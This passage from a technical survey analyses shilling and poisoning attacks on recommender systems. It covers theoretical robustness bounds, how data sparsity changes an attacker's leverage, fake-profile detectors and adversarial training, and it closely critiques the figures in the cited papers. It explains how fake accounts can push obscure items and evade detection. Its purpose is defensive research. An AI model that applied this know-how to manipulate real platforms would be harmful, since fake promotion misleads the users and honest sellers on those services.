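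The guarantee has gaps that matter for shilling. It limits only net damage, so an account that has reduced Ana's prediction error by 0.3 can later increase it by 0.301 on a single film. Overall, Ana is barely worse off than if the account had never existed, but the attacker may have achieved what they wanted.

"Immediate" damage also excludes any harm a rating does to later predictions by changing how the system interprets new data. Resnick and Sami consider this a particular danger in recommenders because attackers who know the algorithm can plan for it. They also list selection bias as a problem for future work. The limiter learns from the items Ana rates, so it can't learn from a misleading prediction about a film she never rates.

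### The cost in discarded information

A recommender that ignored all ratings would be perfectly secure and useless. The influence limiter discards some useful information too, because it can't give new genuine raters much influence before they have earned it. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the amount it discards from each genuine rater, added up over all the items they rate, is at most

$$O\!\left(\log\frac{n}{c}\right)$$

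The $O$ means that the loss grows no faster than the logarithm, apart from a constant factor. A simplified example shows where the logarithm comes from. If a rater starts with an allowance of one thousandth and every helpful rating doubles it, the allowance reaches about 1 after ten ratings. It would take about twenty ratings if the allowance started at one millionth. Planning for a thousand times as many fake accounts therefore adds only about ten ratings to the wait.

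In 2008, they showed that no other method can avoid this loss. Any $(n,c)$-robust algorithm must, in the worst case, discard at least a constant multiple of $\log(n/c)$ information from every genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random, some of whom will look well informed by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess whether Ana will like each film, about one will be right ten times in a row. The system therefore can't trust an account after ten correct predictions, and it has to limit the influence of genuine users with the same record.

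If a platform can limit the number of fake accounts, it can defend itself by discarding some of the information that genuine raters contribute, and the amount it must discard rises slowly with the number of fake accounts. If that number has no limit, any robust recommender has to discard everything that genuine raters contribute. Phone checks and registration fees are therefore useful even when attackers can get past them, because they help limit the number of fake accounts.

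The logarithm can make the loss look smaller than it is. Losing ten ratings' worth of information matters little for someone who has rated 500 films, but it could erase everything the system knows about a user with eight ratings. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a constant factor, so they don't give an exact number of ratings for a real platform.

### Yan and Van Roy's bounds on distortion

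Yan and Van Roy obtain a different guarantee by limiting which algorithms the platform can use. They consider recommenders that learn a probability distribution over users' possible ratings. Such a recommender is linear if training it on two datasets together gives the weighted average of the distributions it would learn from each separately, where each weight is that dataset's share of the profiles.

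Let $r$ be the share of profiles that manipulators supply. For the $k$-th product a user inspects, let $P_k$ be the prediction from honest data alone and $Q_k$ the prediction from all the data. For every linear algorithm, Yan and Van Roy prove that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb E\left[D(P_k\,\|\,Q_k)\right]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of products the user has rated, not the number of fake accounts. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average is over a hypothetical user whose ratings follow the predictions made from honest data. The theorem therefore compares the attacked recommender with its own clean version, not with people's true tastes.

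The bound holds because the combined distribution is $1-r$ parts honest data and $r$ parts manipulated data, so every possible rating history has at least $1-r$ times the probability it has under the honest data alone. The ratio of the honest probability to the combined probability is therefore at most $1/(1-r)$, and its logarithm is at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$. The divergences for the individual ratings add up to the expected value of that logarithm, so their total has the same limit however many products the user rates.

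As the user rates more products, their ratings show more clearly that the honest data fit them better, and the algorithm gives the fake data less weight. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know the algorithm, all the honest ratings and the order in which the user will inspect products, so it doesn't depend on keeping the data or the algorithm secret.

Yan and Van Roy also express the bound as a root-mean-squared change in predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

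$$\text{RMS distortion}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

If 10% of the profiles are fake and the user has rated 22 products, the distortion is below 0.05. Yan and Van Roy conclude that a system that is right 80% of the time without manipulation can still be right 75% of the time if it asks new users to rate 21 products before recommending anything.

The theorem does not fully support that advice, because its bound applies to the average over all the products so far, including the first 21, and manipulators could target only the next one. Suppose the fake profiles match honest tastes on the first 21 products but all like product 22, which the user has a 45% chance of liking according to the honest data. The combined estimate is $0.9\times0.45+0.1\times1=0.505$, so the system predicts a like instead of a dislike. That prediction is right 45% of the time, whereas predicting a dislike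 would be right 55% of the time. The system's accuracy on that product therefore falls by ten percentage points, not five.

A push attack imitates ordinary users on everything except the target. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their result doesn't protect any particular product. They measure average distortion because a platform doesn't know how many manipulators it has or what they want. Their guarantee is more useful against an attacker who wants to degrade recommendations generally than against one who wants to sell a single item.

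The bound also does not apply to every recommender. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which a neighbourhood recommender never recovers from manipulation. Honest users all agree about every product, but each has rated only some of them. Manipulators supply half the profiles by copying each honest profile and filling its gaps with wrong ratings. A third of the neighbours used to predict every second product are wrong, and the RMS distortion stays at $1/(3\sqrt2)$, about 0.24, however many products a user rates. For a linear algorithm with the same share of fake profiles, the bound falls to 0.13 after 20 ratings.

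They also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films, using 4,000 users for training and 1,000 for testing. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles to promote half of the films. Distortion stayed below the bound for kernel density estimation, which is linear, as expected from the theorem. It also stayed below the bound for naive Bayes, which is nearly linear with enough data. The neighbourhood method's distortion was far above the bound for users with long histories.

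The result for naive Bayes is less secure than the one for kernel density estimation. The theoretical guarantee for naive Bayes holds only in the limit of large data, and only if both honest users and manipulators draw their profiles independently from fixed distributions. Manipulators who coordinate don't have to do this. The experiment also used a simple attack that wasn't designed to defeat naive Bayes.

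Yan and Van Roy describe the accuracy of their algorithms as reasonable but not competitive with Netflix's own, and the comparison predates the end of the Netflix Prize in 2009. They say that some related methods, including one based on principal component analysis, are approximately linear under certain assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover graph models such as LightGCN, which learn a single set of vectors from honest and fake data together. For some trained models, researchers have turned to certified bounds on how far an attack within a stated budget can change a recommendation.

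### Whether to publish attack code

RecAD, ARLib and ShillingREC make working attack code available to anyone, including people who want to manipulate a real service. Cheng and colleagues defend research on attacks on the grounds that defences need to be tested on datasets that contain fake users. Platforms can't readily supply these datasets, they argue, so researchers have to generate their own. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* adds that researchers need to understand how attackers work to protect against them.

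Platforms can also do more with the code than outsiders. A platform has the real model and all its data, so it can run an attack privately, retrain the model and measure the target's hit ratio for every user. An outsider must guess at the model and usually sees only the public pages and the recommendations that the fake accounts receive. The code also doesn't provide those accounts or get them past fraud checks.

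The argument against publishing attack code is that good code could reduce the number of fake accounts an attacker needs. Mao and colleagues claim a noticeable effect with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users, where earlier attacks typically needed more than 1%. On a platform with a million users, that means 500 accounts instead of more than 10,000. Their evidence is thin, because the small gain in their MovieLens test could easily be due to chance, but a better method could work with that few accounts. Small services are especially exposed, because they may not have anyone to test their systems with the same code.

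Whether to publish attack code probably depends on the attack. The random and bandwagon attacks can be described in a sentence, so withholding their code would protect almost nobody, while sharing it helps researchers run the same test. Code for an optimisation attack gives an outsider more help, but they still need suitable data and a surrogate that resembles the victim model. A tool that collects recommendations from live sites and trains the surrogate automatically would remove that obstacle. The case for withholding code is strongest for such a tool, but researchers could still publish the fake profiles it generated on public datasets so that others can test their defences.

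## Why sparse data helps attackers and hinders defenders

The effect of a given number of fake accounts depends on how much genuine data the recommender has, and most recommenders have little data on any one user or item. Sparse data give each fake interaction more weight and make a short fake profile look ordinary. But they also give the attacker less information to learn from and fewer users to reach, so a sparser dataset isn't always easier to attack.

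### Density and the length of histories

Density describes the whole matrix, but an attacker promotes particular items to particular users. What matters more directly is how many interactions the target item has and how many each user has. The averages follow from the density:

$$\text{interactions per item}=\text{density}\times|U|,\qquad \text{interactions per user}=\text{density}\times|I|$$

Here $|U|$ is the number of users and $|I|$ is the number of items. A service with many users can therefore have a nearly empty matrix and still hold plenty of data on its average item. The table shows this for the three datasets in Wang and colleagues' RecAD experiments.

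| Dataset | Users | Items | Density | Interactions per user | Interactions per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,950 | 3,702 | 2.58% | 95 | 153 |
| Amazon games | 3,179 | 5,600 | 0.22% | 12 | 7 |
| Yelp | 54,632 | 34,474 | 0.07% | 24 | 39 |

Yelp is a third as dense as Amazon games, but its average item has more than five times as many interactions.

The MovieLens density is the corrected one. With the misprinted 0.257%, MovieLens-1M and Amazon games would look about equally sparse.

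Sampling can shorten users' rating histories without changing the density of the data. In *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019) started with a Yelp dataset of 731,000 ratings from about 25,000 users on 25,000 businesses. To save computing time, they drew a random sample of about 5,000 users and 5,000 businesses. The density stayed at about 0.1%, but the average user's history fell from nearly 30 ratings to fewer than five, because most of the businesses each person had rated were left out of the sample.

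### Leverage over items with few ratings

Suppose an attacker adds 20 five-star ratings to a product whose genuine ratings average three stars. With $n$ genuine ratings and $m$ fake ones, the average rises by

$$\frac{m}{n+m}\,(5-3)$$

An attacker who adds 20 fake five-star ratings to a product with 5 genuine ratings can raise its average from 3.0 to 4.6. If the product has 5,000 genuine ratings averaging 3.0, the same 20 fake ratings raise the average to only 3.008, and the attacker would need 20,000 to reach 4.6.

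Few modern recommenders rank items by average rating, but fake accounts can influence learned vectors to a similar degree. LightGCN builds an item's vector from the vectors of its users. If all accounts have equally long histories, 20 fake accounts contribute 80% of the weight in the first step's sum for an item with 5 genuine users, and 0.4% for an item with 5,000 genuine users.

The usual attack budget, a fixed share $b$ of the genuine users, adds to this effect. If every fake account interacts with the target, there are $b|U|$ fake interactions on it. An average item has $d|U|$ genuine ones, where $d$ is the density, so the ratio of fake to genuine interactions is

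$$\frac{b\,|U|}{d\,|U|}=\frac{b}{d}$$

Xie and colleagues used a 1% budget on datasets with densities of 1.17%, 0.24% and 0.06%. For an average item, that allows about 0.9, 4 and 16 fake interactions per genuine one, respectively, so the same percentage budget gives an attacker much more influence on the sparsest dataset.

### Short profiles as camouflage

In the Yelp sample used by Deldjoo and colleagues, a fake account that rates the target and four other businesses has about as many ratings as an ordinary user. A platform that deleted every account with five or fewer ratings would lose many of its genuine users.

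A short profile also contains less evidence of manipulation. One way to find fakes is to look for items that rarely appear together in genuine histories. A profile with 95 items contains 4,465 pairs to check, while one with five items contains ten. In a sparse matrix, most pairs of items have no users in common, so an unfamiliar combination is weak evidence that a profile is fake.

The target item is harder to disguise than the fake accounts. Hardly anyone would notice if twenty fake ratings took a popular product from 5,000 ratings to 5,020, but an increase from 5 to 25 on an obscure product is conspicuous. Attackers therefore have the most leverage over items with few ratings, where their activity is also easiest to see. But they can make the increase less obvious by spreading the ratings over several months, and a new product may gain ratings just as quickly for honest reasons.

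### What sparse data costs the attacker

Fake profiles usually need items in common with genuine users to influence them. If an attacker picks filler items at random, the expected number shared with an average user is the number of filler items multiplied by the dataset's density. With profiles of average length, this is 2.4 items on RecAD's version of MovieLens-1M, but only 0.024 on Amazon games and 0.016 on Yelp. On Amazon games, about one genuine user in 40 would share an item other than the target with a given fake profile.

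Too little overlap could help explain why the random attack never got its targets into the top 100 on Amazon games. It can't be the whole explanation, because the average attack also picks filler items at random, yet it raised HR@50 to 0.0463 on the same dataset.

Bandwagon and segment attacks create more overlap. But an attacker who wants to match users' tastes has to learn them from the same sparse data, and a surrogate model trained on a few interactions per item may learn poor vectors.

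In a 2019 experiment, Deldjoo and colleagues tested how a user's own history affects an attack. The attacker tried to get one chosen item into one chosen user's top ten. In one version, the attacker knew some of the victim's preferences, opened an account with those preferences and used the resulting recommendations to fill half of each fake profile. In the other, the attacker used the favourite items of the victim's 50 nearest neighbours. They divided users at the median number of ratings and tested four recommenders, two of them neighbourhood methods.

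The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four recommenders and over attacks with 2, 10, 20 and 50 fake profiles.

| Dataset | Source of filler items | Less active users | More active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Recommendations | 0.288 | 0.440 |
| Yelp | Neighbours | 0.667 | 0.725 |
| MovieLens-1M | Recommendations | 0.211 | 0.121 |
| MovieLens-1M | Neighbours | 0.420 | 0.256 |

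Users with short histories were harder to attack on Yelp but easier to attack on MovieLens-1M. Deldjoo and colleagues conjecture that short Yelp histories gave the attacker too little to imitate, while fake profiles had less influence on active MovieLens users because those users' neighbours had rich histories.

Both results could fit a single pattern in which vulnerability rises with the length of a user's history and then falls. "Less active" meant something very different on the two datasets, since the average history was about 5 ratings on Yelp and 166 on MovieLens-1M. The experiment can't confirm the pattern because it didn't report results by exact history length. It was also small, with hit ratios consistent with only about 30 user-item pairs in each group.

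### A regression over 97,200 simulated attacks

Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, studied the question on a larger scale. They drew 600 random samples from each of MovieLens-20M, Yelp and the music dataset LFM-1b. On every sample, they ran six attacks with three budgets against three recommenders: a user-based neighbourhood method, an item-based one and MF. This made 97,200 simulations in total.

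For each combination of dataset, attack and recommender, they fitted a linear regression:

$$\Delta\text{HR@10}=\theta_0+\sum_{c=1}^{6}\theta_c x_c+\varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the increase in the targets' hit ratio. Each $x_c$ is a characteristic of the sample, measured relative to its average, and $\theta_c$ estimates how attack success changes with that characteristic when the other five stay the same. The constant $\theta_0$ is the expected increase for an average sample, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the regression doesn't explain. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequally ratings are spread across items or users, from 0 when all have the same number to 1 when a single one has them all.

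| Characteristic | Definition | Usual association with attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Logarithm of users × items | Negative for neighbourhood methods, mixed for MF |
| Shape | Logarithm of users ÷ items | Positive |
| Density | Logarithm of the share of filled cells | Negative |
| Item inequality | Gini coefficient of ratings per item | Mixed |
| User inequality | Gini coefficient of ratings per user | Mixed |
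| Rating spread | Standard deviation of ratings | Almost none |

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), the doctoral thesis of Merra, one of the researchers, contains the full results for the 1% budget. The six characteristics together explained about 66% to 91% of the variation in attack success.

The density coefficient for the random attack on the user-based method was −0.189 on MovieLens-20M. The regression uses base-10 logarithms, so doubling the density was associated with a 0.057 smaller increase in hit ratio. Merra suggests that more genuine ratings make similarities between users more accurate and so reduce the influence of fake profiles. Matrix factorisation on Yelp was an exception, with a positive coefficient for five of the six attacks. When the researchers pooled the three datasets, the coefficient was negative for every attack and recommender.

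The attacks were far more successful than in the RecAD library experiments, where the random attack lowered HR@10 on Yelp from 0.0114 to 0.0078. With a 1% budget, the random attack on the user-based method raised HR@10 by an average of 0.179 on MovieLens-20M, 0.609 on Yelp and 0.717 on LFM-1b.

One likely reason is that the neighbourhood methods in this study predicted star ratings by starting from the overall average and adjusting for items rated higher or lower than usual. Fake five-star ratings on an obscure item increase its adjustment and can raise its predicted rating for everyone, including users who have nothing in common with the fake accounts. The samples also had at most 2,500 items, so the target had fewer competitors.

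The association between density and attack success is fairly consistent, but the size of the effect is much less certain. On LFM-1b, the density coefficient for the same attack and recommender was −1.546. This implies a difference of about 2.05 in the hit ratio between the sparsest sample (0.4% density) and the densest (8.5%), which is impossible because hit ratios range from 0 to 1. The samples probably didn't vary enough in density while keeping the other characteristics constant, so the coefficient describes combinations of density and other characteristics that hardly occurred.

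Part of the density effect also comes from the 1% budget, which gives the attacker more fake interactions per genuine one on sparser samples. A cleaner test would delete random ratings from a single matrix while keeping the users, items and number of fake accounts the same. Although the study is about sparsity, its samples were much denser than the full datasets, averaging 0.7% for Yelp and 1.6% for LFM-1b, compared with 0.10% and 0.04% in full.

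The same team presented the approach again in 2021, in *A regression framework to interpret the robustness of recommender systems*, so that paper isn't independent confirmation.

### Comparing datasets

Of RecAD's three datasets, Amazon games was where the AIA attack had by far its largest effect. If higher density made attacks less effective, we would expect Yelp to be the easiest to attack instead.

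| Dataset | Density | Average HR@50 over all items | Targets before attack | Targets after AIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 2.58% | 0.0135 | 0.0297 | 0.0459 |
| Amazon games | 0.22% | 0.0089 | 0.0003 | 0.4278 |
| Yelp | 0.07% | 0.0015 | 0.0375 | 0.0465 |

Every user receives 50 items, so the hit ratios of all the items add up to 50, and their average is 50 divided by the number of items in the catalogue.

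By this standard, the target items weren't comparable. If each hit ratio refers to a single target or an average over several, Yelp's targets started out about 26 times as visible as an average item, while those on Amazon games were about a thirtieth as visible as average. The comparison is therefore partly between fairly popular businesses and obscure games, which would matter even if the two datasets were equally dense.

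The unreported attack budget makes the results even harder to interpret. If Wang and colleagues used 50 fake accounts on each dataset, the attacker had about seven fake interactions per genuine one on an average Amazon game, and 1.3 on an average Yelp business. With a 1% budget, the ratios would be about 5 for Amazon and 14 for Yelp. Either dataset could therefore have given the attacker more leverage, depending on how the budget was set.

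Xie and colleagues used the same percentage budget and the same number of targets on every dataset, which makes the comparison fairer. Against LightGCN, the RevAdv attack raised HR@20 by 18% on MovieLens-1M and by 67% on Gowalla, a set of location check-ins. On Amazon books, the sparsest of the three, it raised HR@20 by only 8%, from 0.00158 to 0.00170.

One explanation for this result is the size of the catalogue, since 91,599 books were competing for the same 20 recommendation slots, compared with 3,232 films. Leverage alone would predict the opposite result, because the attacker had about 16 fake interactions per genuine one on an average book. Xie and colleagues give a similar explanation for why larger budgets helped less on Gowalla, which has 14,007 locations, than on MovieLens-1M. Even if sparse data make an item's vector easier to change, the item may still have to overtake thousands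 of others before anyone sees it.

### Popular and unpopular targets

Xie and colleagues also compared popular and unpopular targets within MovieLens-1M, keeping the dataset and budget the same. They drew popular targets from the top 20% of films and unpopular ones from the remaining 80%. The table shows HR@20 before and after the RevAdv attack.

| Victim | Popular targets | Relative gain | Unpopular targets | Relative gain |
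|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0871 → 0.1107 | 27% | 0.0026 → 0.0049 | 88% |
| MF with BPR | 0.0467 → 0.0551 | 18% | 0.0029 → 0.0041 | 41% |
| LightGCN | 0.0813 → 0.1027 | 26% | 0.0046 → 0.0078 | 70% |
| SGL | 0.0742 → 0.1035 | 39% | 0.0035 → 0.0067 | 91% |

For every model, unpopular targets gained more in relative terms, but popular targets gained about seven to ten times as much in absolute terms. LightGCN's gains correspond to about 129 more of the dataset's 6,014 users for popular targets and 19 more for unpopular ones.

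Leverage is compatible with both results. Fake accounts may change an unpopular film's vector more, but the film starts much further from most users' top twenty. A popular film may be just outside the list for many people, so a small change can bring it in. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that the vectors of unpopular items are less stable and lie further from those of real users.

The contrast is even sharper in the tests that promoted films to women while trying not to affect men. These tests scored an attack by the difference between the two groups' hit ratios. SharpAP improved RevAdv's score on WRMF by a reported 600% for unpopular targets and 30% for popular ones. The absolute gain was smaller for unpopular targets, whose score rose from 0.0014 to 0.0105, than for popular ones, whose score rose from 0.0412 to 0.0537.

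The right measure depends on the question. The absolute gain measures how many more people see the item, while the relative gain measures how much the attack changes the item's audience compared with its original size. For a seller with a few dozen customers, 19 more potential buyers could be worth a lot.

### What k-core filtering removes

Many experiments leave out the sparsest users and items. In k-core filtering, researchers remove every user and item with fewer than $k$ interactions. Each removal can push others below $k$, so researchers repeat the process until every remaining user and item has at least $k$ interactions.

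A filter with $k=2$ would remove film E from the five-film example because only Eva has watched it. Eva would then have only film D in her history, so the filter would remove her too. The remaining four users and four films would have 10 interactions in 16 cells, raising the density from 48% to 62.5%. The experiment could no longer include the attack, because film E was the item the attacker wanted to promote.

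Real filters have the same effect on a larger scale. Xie and colleagues removed users and items with fewer than 15 interactions from Gowalla and fewer than 10 from Amazon books. The limit of 10 excludes any product with only five genuine ratings, like the one in the leverage example. It also excludes new products and many products whose sellers have the strongest reason to cheat.

The ten-interaction minimum that Wang and colleagues describe can't hold for every item in their Amazon games data, because the average game has only 6.9 interactions. They may have filtered only the users, or removed low ratings after filtering. Either way, the dataset kept obscure games that the stated rule would have excluded, and this is where AIA had its largest effect.

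Filtering may also affect who receives the recommendations. The CiaoDVD results in the ShillingREC paper appear to cover 462 of the full dataset's 17,615 users. If a minimum history length excluded the rest, the results apply to the most active 3% of users. Alternatively, the training data may have included all users, with only 462 evaluated.

The overall bias from filtering is hard to predict. Removing obscure items makes attacks look less powerful, and removing short histories makes short fake profiles easier to spot, but a denser dataset gives the attacker more to learn from. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same attack before and after filtering, with the same targets and number of fake accounts. The targets would have to be items that pass the filter, so obscure items would need a separate test on the unfiltered data.

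### Sparsity, natural noise and imbalance

Sparse data can also make recommendations worse when there is no attacker. Cheng and colleagues call a recommender's ability to cope with unintended problems "non-adversarial robustness". Their examples of such problems are data sparsity, natural noise and data imbalance.

Natural noise consists of misleading interactions by genuine users. It can occur at any density, but it does more harm when data is sparse and each user has few interactions. One accidental click is 1% of a history with 100 interactions and 20% of a history with five. Noise can also help fake accounts blend in, because genuine users have odd items in their histories too.

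Imbalance means interactions are unevenly distributed across items. Suppose 100 items have 1,000 interactions between them. If every item has 10, the Gini coefficient is 0. If one item has 901 and the other 99 have one each, it is 0.89. The density is the same in both cases, but in the second, 20 fake accounts targeting any one of those 99 items would outnumber its single genuine user.

Fixing one of these problems can make an attack easier. A platform might correct for imbalance by giving extra weight to interactions with rarely viewed items, but fake clicks on those items would then also count for more. If it instead refused to recommend anything with fewer than 50 interactions, an attacker with 60 accounts could still get an unknown product past that limit, while the rule would exclude a product from an honest seller with 30 customers.

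## How defences work and how they fare in tests

The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* divides defences into those a platform applies before training its recommender and those it applies during training. Detectors pick out suspected fake profiles for the platform to remove before training. Robust training keeps all the data but changes how the model learns, so that fakes do less harm. Some defences also have a certified bound, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a recommendation by more than a stated amount.

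### What detectors look for

A supervised detector learns from profiles labelled as genuine or fake. Cheng and colleagues point out that real services rarely have such labels. A semi-supervised detector needs only a few labels and also learns from unlabelled profiles. An unsupervised detector uses no labels and relies on an assumption about how fake profiles differ from genuine ones.

RecAD's experiments cover six detectors:

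| Detector | Type | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| DegreeSAD | Supervised | Popularity of the items in a profile |
| CoDetector | Supervised | User vectors learned from ratings and from overlaps with other users |
| BayesDetector | Supervised | User vectors combined with a Bayesian model |
| SemiSAD | Semi-supervised | Profile statistics, learned from a few labelled and many unlabelled profiles |
| PCASelectUser | Unsupervised | How little a user contributes to the main patterns in the matrix |
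| FAP | Unsupervised | Links to suspicious users through shared items |

DegreeSAD relies on the fact that most people interact mainly with popular items. An account with randomly chosen filler items has more obscure items than a typical user's account, though a bandwagon attack partly reduces this difference.

PCASelectUser uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. Genuine users differ along these patterns, such as a taste for horror films or for musicals. Fake profiles produced by a single rule tend to resemble one another and add little to the main patterns, so the detector flags the users who contribute least. An attacker who copies genuine tastes undermines the assumption that fake profiles contribute little.

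Wang and colleagues give no reference for FAP, but the name probably stands for fraudulent action propagation, a method that passes suspicion from users to the items they rated, and from those items to the other people who rated them. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) cites the paper that method comes from.

### RecAD's detector results

Wang and colleagues tested the six detectors on fake profiles from five attacks: AIA, Leg-UP, WGAN, random and segment. The table below gives the range of results across the attacks. Recall is the share of fake profiles that a detector found, and precision is the share of flagged profiles that were fake. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's other figures.

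| Detector | Recall | Precision | Genuine users wrongly flagged | Implied share of fakes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegreeSAD | 63% | 72% | 16% | About 39% |
| CoDetector | 84–86% | 80–84% | 12–14% | About 39% |
| BayesDetector | 90–91% | 90–92% | 5–6% | About 39% |
| SemiSAD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8–11% |
| PCASelectUser | 0–6% | 0–17% | 1–2% | About 5% |
| FAP (AIA, Leg-UP and WGAN only) | 18–34% | 53–100% | 0–1% | 4–5% |

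SemiSAD labelled every profile genuine. Wang and colleagues write that it misclassified both real and fake data, but in their results it misclassified only the fakes. They attribute the errors to the attack budget, which left SemiSAD too few fake profiles to learn from.

Even so, SemiSAD scores well for genuine users on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Its F1 for these users was 0.943 to 0.959, compared with 0.940 to 0.945 for BayesDetector. A detector that does nothing can therefore match or beat one that finds nine fakes in ten if readers look only at the scores for genuine users. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report scores for both genuine and fake users.

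PCASelectUser's results are precise enough to reconstruct the test. They are consistent with a detector that flagged exactly 100 profiles each time, after 297 fake accounts were added to the 5,950 genuine users in RecAD's copy of MovieLens-1M, an increase of 5%. Of the 100 flagged profiles, 10 were fake in the AIA test, 17 in each of the Leg-UP and WGAN tests, and none in the random and segment tests.

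If this reconstruction is right, PCASelectUser could have found at most a third of the fakes, however accurately it selected users, which partly explains its low recall. Its precision is still poor, since at least 83 of every 100 users it flagged were genuine. Flagging users at random would catch about five fakes per 100.

### Detectors tested on different mixtures

The detectors' scores aren't directly comparable because the share of fakes in the test data differed. That share can be calculated from the scores, as with BayesDetector's results against AIA. If the test had 1,000 fakes, the detector found 910 of them (91.0%). Its precision of 91.5% means that it flagged about 995 profiles, so about 85 of those were genuine. These 85 made up 5.4% of the genuine users, so there were about 1,570 genuine users and fakes made up roughly 39% of the data.

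The same calculation for PCASelectUser gives about 5%. Recall doesn't depend directly on this share, but precision does:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of profiles that are fake, $r$ is the detector's recall and $f$ is the share of genuine users it wrongly flags.

If 1% of a service's 10,000 accounts were fake, BayesDetector, with a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.054, would find 91 of the 100 fakes and flag about 535 of the 9,900 genuine users. Its precision would be 91/626, or about 15%. If 5% of the accounts were fake, the share used for PCASelectUser, BayesDetector's precision would be about 47%.

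BayesDetector would still find far more fakes than PCASelectUser, but it would also wrongly flag more than 5% of a platform's genuine users. These users may get worse recommendations if the platform only leaves them out of training, and the harm is much greater if it closes their accounts.

This calculation assumes BayesDetector keeps the same recall and false-positive rate on a service with few fakes. It might do worse, because a supervised detector would have fewer fakes to learn from.

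The supervised detectors' results are also surprisingly uniform. DegreeSAD judges profiles by item popularity, and the attacks choose their items in very different ways, yet it found between 62.7% and 63.2% of the fakes in all five tests. This may be because most of the labelled fakes were the same in every test and only a minority came from the attack under study. If so, the results would be a poor measure of how well these detectors handle each attack.

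FAP's scores for the random and segment attacks are missing from the table above because they can't all be right. For fakes from the random attack, the text version of the paper lists a precision of 0.920, a recall of 0.647 and an F1 of 0.967, but that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.760. For the segment attack, the F1 of 0.961 is lower than both the precision (0.968) and the recall (0.969), which is impossible. The errors probably go beyond F1, because the precision and recall for fakes, together with the share of genuine users flagged, imply that more than 90% of the profiles in these two tests were fake. Anyone quoting these scores should check them against the original PDF.

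### When filtering made the target more visible

Wang and colleagues also measured the hit ratio (HR), which is how often target items appeared in recommendation lists, on MovieLens-1M before and after PCASelectUser filtered the data. The bandwagon attack's hit ratio fell at all four list lengths. Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 of any attack before filtering and the lowest afterwards. But the targets of the average and WGAN attacks appeared in more lists after filtering.

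Wang and colleagues suggest that these two attacks may produce profiles indistinguishable from real ones, or that PCASelectUser may not account for how the attacks generate them. Either could explain why filtering failed to lower the targets, but not why it raised them.

Another possible explanation is that the filter removed genuine users and left the fakes, which then had more influence on the model. In the reconstructed counts for WGAN, the filter removed 83 genuine users and 17 fakes, which lowered the fakes' share of all profiles from 4.75% to 4.56%. The fakes could have gained influence only if the 83 genuine users had much longer histories than average.

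Results for two other attacks also count against this explanation. PCASelectUser scored the same against Leg-UP and WGAN, yet Leg-UP's hit ratio fell sharply. In the random attack test, the filter removed only genuine users, but Wang and colleagues don't list that attack among the reversals. The paper has no detector scores for the average attack, so the explanation is untested for that attack.

A simpler possibility is that both attacks had backfired before filtering. They left their targets' HR@50 well below its clean value, and lower than any of the other six attacks did. If an attack pushes its own target down, a filter that weakens the attack should let the target recover. The rise could therefore mean that the filter worked, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a success for the attacker.

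This can't fully explain the WGAN result if the rise was large, because removing 17 of 297 fakes should undo only a little of the damage. Chance may have contributed, since before filtering WGAN's target was in the top ten for about 14 users and the average attack's target for about 10, so a few more users could have produced a reversal. A useful control would be to remove 100 users at random, retrain the model several times and measure how much the hit ratio changes.

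These results show why researchers need to measure both label accuracy and the target's final exposure. PCASelectUser had identical label scores against WGAN and Leg-UP, but one target rose and the other fell. Its overall accuracy against WGAN was about 94.2%, below the 95.2% it would have scored by labelling every user genuine.

Measuring the target item's exposure alone isn't enough either, because a filter could reduce it by deleting thousands of genuine users. Wang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of evaluation. Neither covers the accuracy of genuine users' recommendations, so researchers should check that too.

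### Training the model to withstand changes

Adversarial personalised ranking (APR), which Xiangnan He and co-authors published in 2018, trains a recommender to work well even when its vectors shift slightly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, write its objective as

$$L_{\text{AT}}(\Theta)=L(\Theta)+\lambda L(\Theta+\Delta^{*}),\qquad \Delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta)$$

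Here $\Theta$ contains all the user and item vectors, and $L$ is the ordinary training loss. In each step, the method finds the small change $\Delta^{*}$ that harms the recommendations most. In practice, it moves the vectors a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then adjusts the original vectors to reduce the loss both with and without this change, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss with the change.

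Fake profiles also work by shifting vectors, so a model that is robust to such shifts should be harder to manipulate. SharpAP applies a similar idea to attacks by improving fake profiles against a slightly altered surrogate model.

The protection is indirect, however. The distance $\epsilon$ doesn't correspond to any particular number of fake accounts, and the change that most harms recommendations overall may not be the one that promotes the target. The training loss also includes the fake accounts' interactions, so APR preserves what the model learned from them as well as from genuine users.

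Choosing $\epsilon$ is difficult because a large value can make recommendations worse for everyone, while a small one may not protect the users an attack affects. Zhang and colleagues argue that most users don't need much protection. They ran random and bandwagon attacks on MF and LightGCN using the Gowalla data, and checked ten times during training which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never had one, and hardly any had one at every check.

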